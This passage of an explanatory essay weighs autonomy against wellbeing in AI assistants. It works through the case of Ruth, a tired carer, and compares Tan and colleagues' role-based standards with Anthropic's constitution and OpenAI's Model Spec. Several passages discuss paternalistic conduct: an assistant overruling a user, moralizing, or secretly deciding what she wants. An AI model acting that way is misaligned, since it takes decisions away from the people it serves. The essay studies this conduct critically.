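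The best policy is to carry out Ruth's plan and tell her what she gives up by following it. The assistant books all seven evenings and finds a lunchtime appointment with the dentist. It tells her that she will get about five and a half hours of sleep a night, and that she would get four more hours over the week if her brother took his two evenings. If she would rather be there herself, it leaves the plan as it is. The assistant doesn't need a number for her welfare to do this, because Ruth can check the hours of sleep herself and decide how much they matter.

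This policy still requires judgement. Ruth already knows that she is tired, and a reminder every morning would annoy her or make her feel guilty about her own health as well as her father's. The assistant need only mention the lost sleep when she makes the plan, and again if something important changes. It should speak more firmly if she plans to drive home late at night when she is too tired to drive safely, because she would also put other people on the road at risk. Telling Ruth about her lost sleep also doesn't help her get more rest. If she had no brother, the assistant could help her look for respite care, but it could not make the council provide any.

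### Standards that fit an assistant's role

Tan and colleagues argue more generally that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles instead of matching people's preferences. A person's preferences change over time and from one context to another, so an assistant may have no single set of preferences to match. They think learning a reward function can still suit narrow tasks in which people will trade one consideration against another. Planning a delivery route might be one. For an assistant that helps with many parts of someone's life, they propose as the standard the "normative ideal" of a good assistant. They think everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on what that ideal requires.

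A good human assistant would plan the week Ruth asked for and remind her about the dentist, but wouldn't ring her brother without her permission. A sleep coach would have more reason to object to her finishing at midnight, because she would have hired the coach to help her sleep. The same estimate of her welfare can therefore justify different behaviour in different roles.

But people disagree about what a good assistant does, especially about how often it should raise an unwelcome subject. They may also disagree about who should take part in the negotiation. Ruth's father and brother have a stake in how she spends her evenings, and so does a council that would otherwise have to pay for care. They might favour an assistant that encourages daughters to carry on caring. Tan and colleagues think standards based on agreement can respect each person as an individual, but whether they do depends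 on how much power someone like Ruth has to refuse. They present a research agenda and do not claim to prove their case.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

AI companies now write many of these standards themselves. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and it includes both autonomy and wellbeing in its account of helping someone. Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a user wants to fix a bug in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so, but it should then try to fix the bug as the user asks.

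Claude should also consider users' long-term flourishing, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". If a user says her boss will fire her unless she fixes some code, Claude might notice her stress and consider whether to address it. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their interest, but it also considers moralizing disrespectful.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized it around five values. Its models should do what people actually intend, cause as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support human agency, and show care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.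 Care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone the model's work affects, which in Ruth's case would include her father.

OpenAI's examples resemble the problem of planning Ruth's week. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a model helping someone compare job offers can use priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should ask him about it once and place the order if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't question him. Ruth could similarly ask the assistant to check with her if she tries to cancel the dentist, without letting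 it overrule her.

Clubic also reports that OpenAI considers it paternalistic for a model to decide secretly what a user really wants. The model can help someone reconsider before she sends an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will want as a decision she has made. This rule would stop an assistant from booking Mira's Fridays just because it could predict how she would spend them.

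Both companies therefore support something like helping Ruth with her plan while telling her what she will give up, and they differ more in emphasis. Anthropic explicitly asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing. Wellbeing is not one of OpenAI's five values, although care comes close, and according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added guidance in October 2025 on mental health and on supporting users' ties to other people. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules for action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. An assistant trained on Anthropic's approach might have to judge for itself when to mention Ruth's sleep, while OpenAI's examples give more specific guidance about when to ask a question.

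These describe what the companies want and are not evidence of how an assistant would treat a real carer. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to its constitution. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI has made a similar admission about its current models.

Both companies also refer to what a person would endorse on reflection. Anthropic uses this to decide which kinds of reliance on Claude are acceptable, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI wants its model to check with users who might not endorse their own requests. This test is good for avoiding overruling a commitment, because Ruth would still want to be with her father after thinking about it. But a model that checked only for requests she might regret might never mention her sleep.

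Anthropic also wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". This is good advice for many requests, but it is the wrong reason to help Ruth. She may have correctly judged that the week will be bad for her and still decided to go ahead. Claude should plan the week because the decision is hers. If Claude took her decision as proof that the week was good for her, it would see no downside to tell her about.
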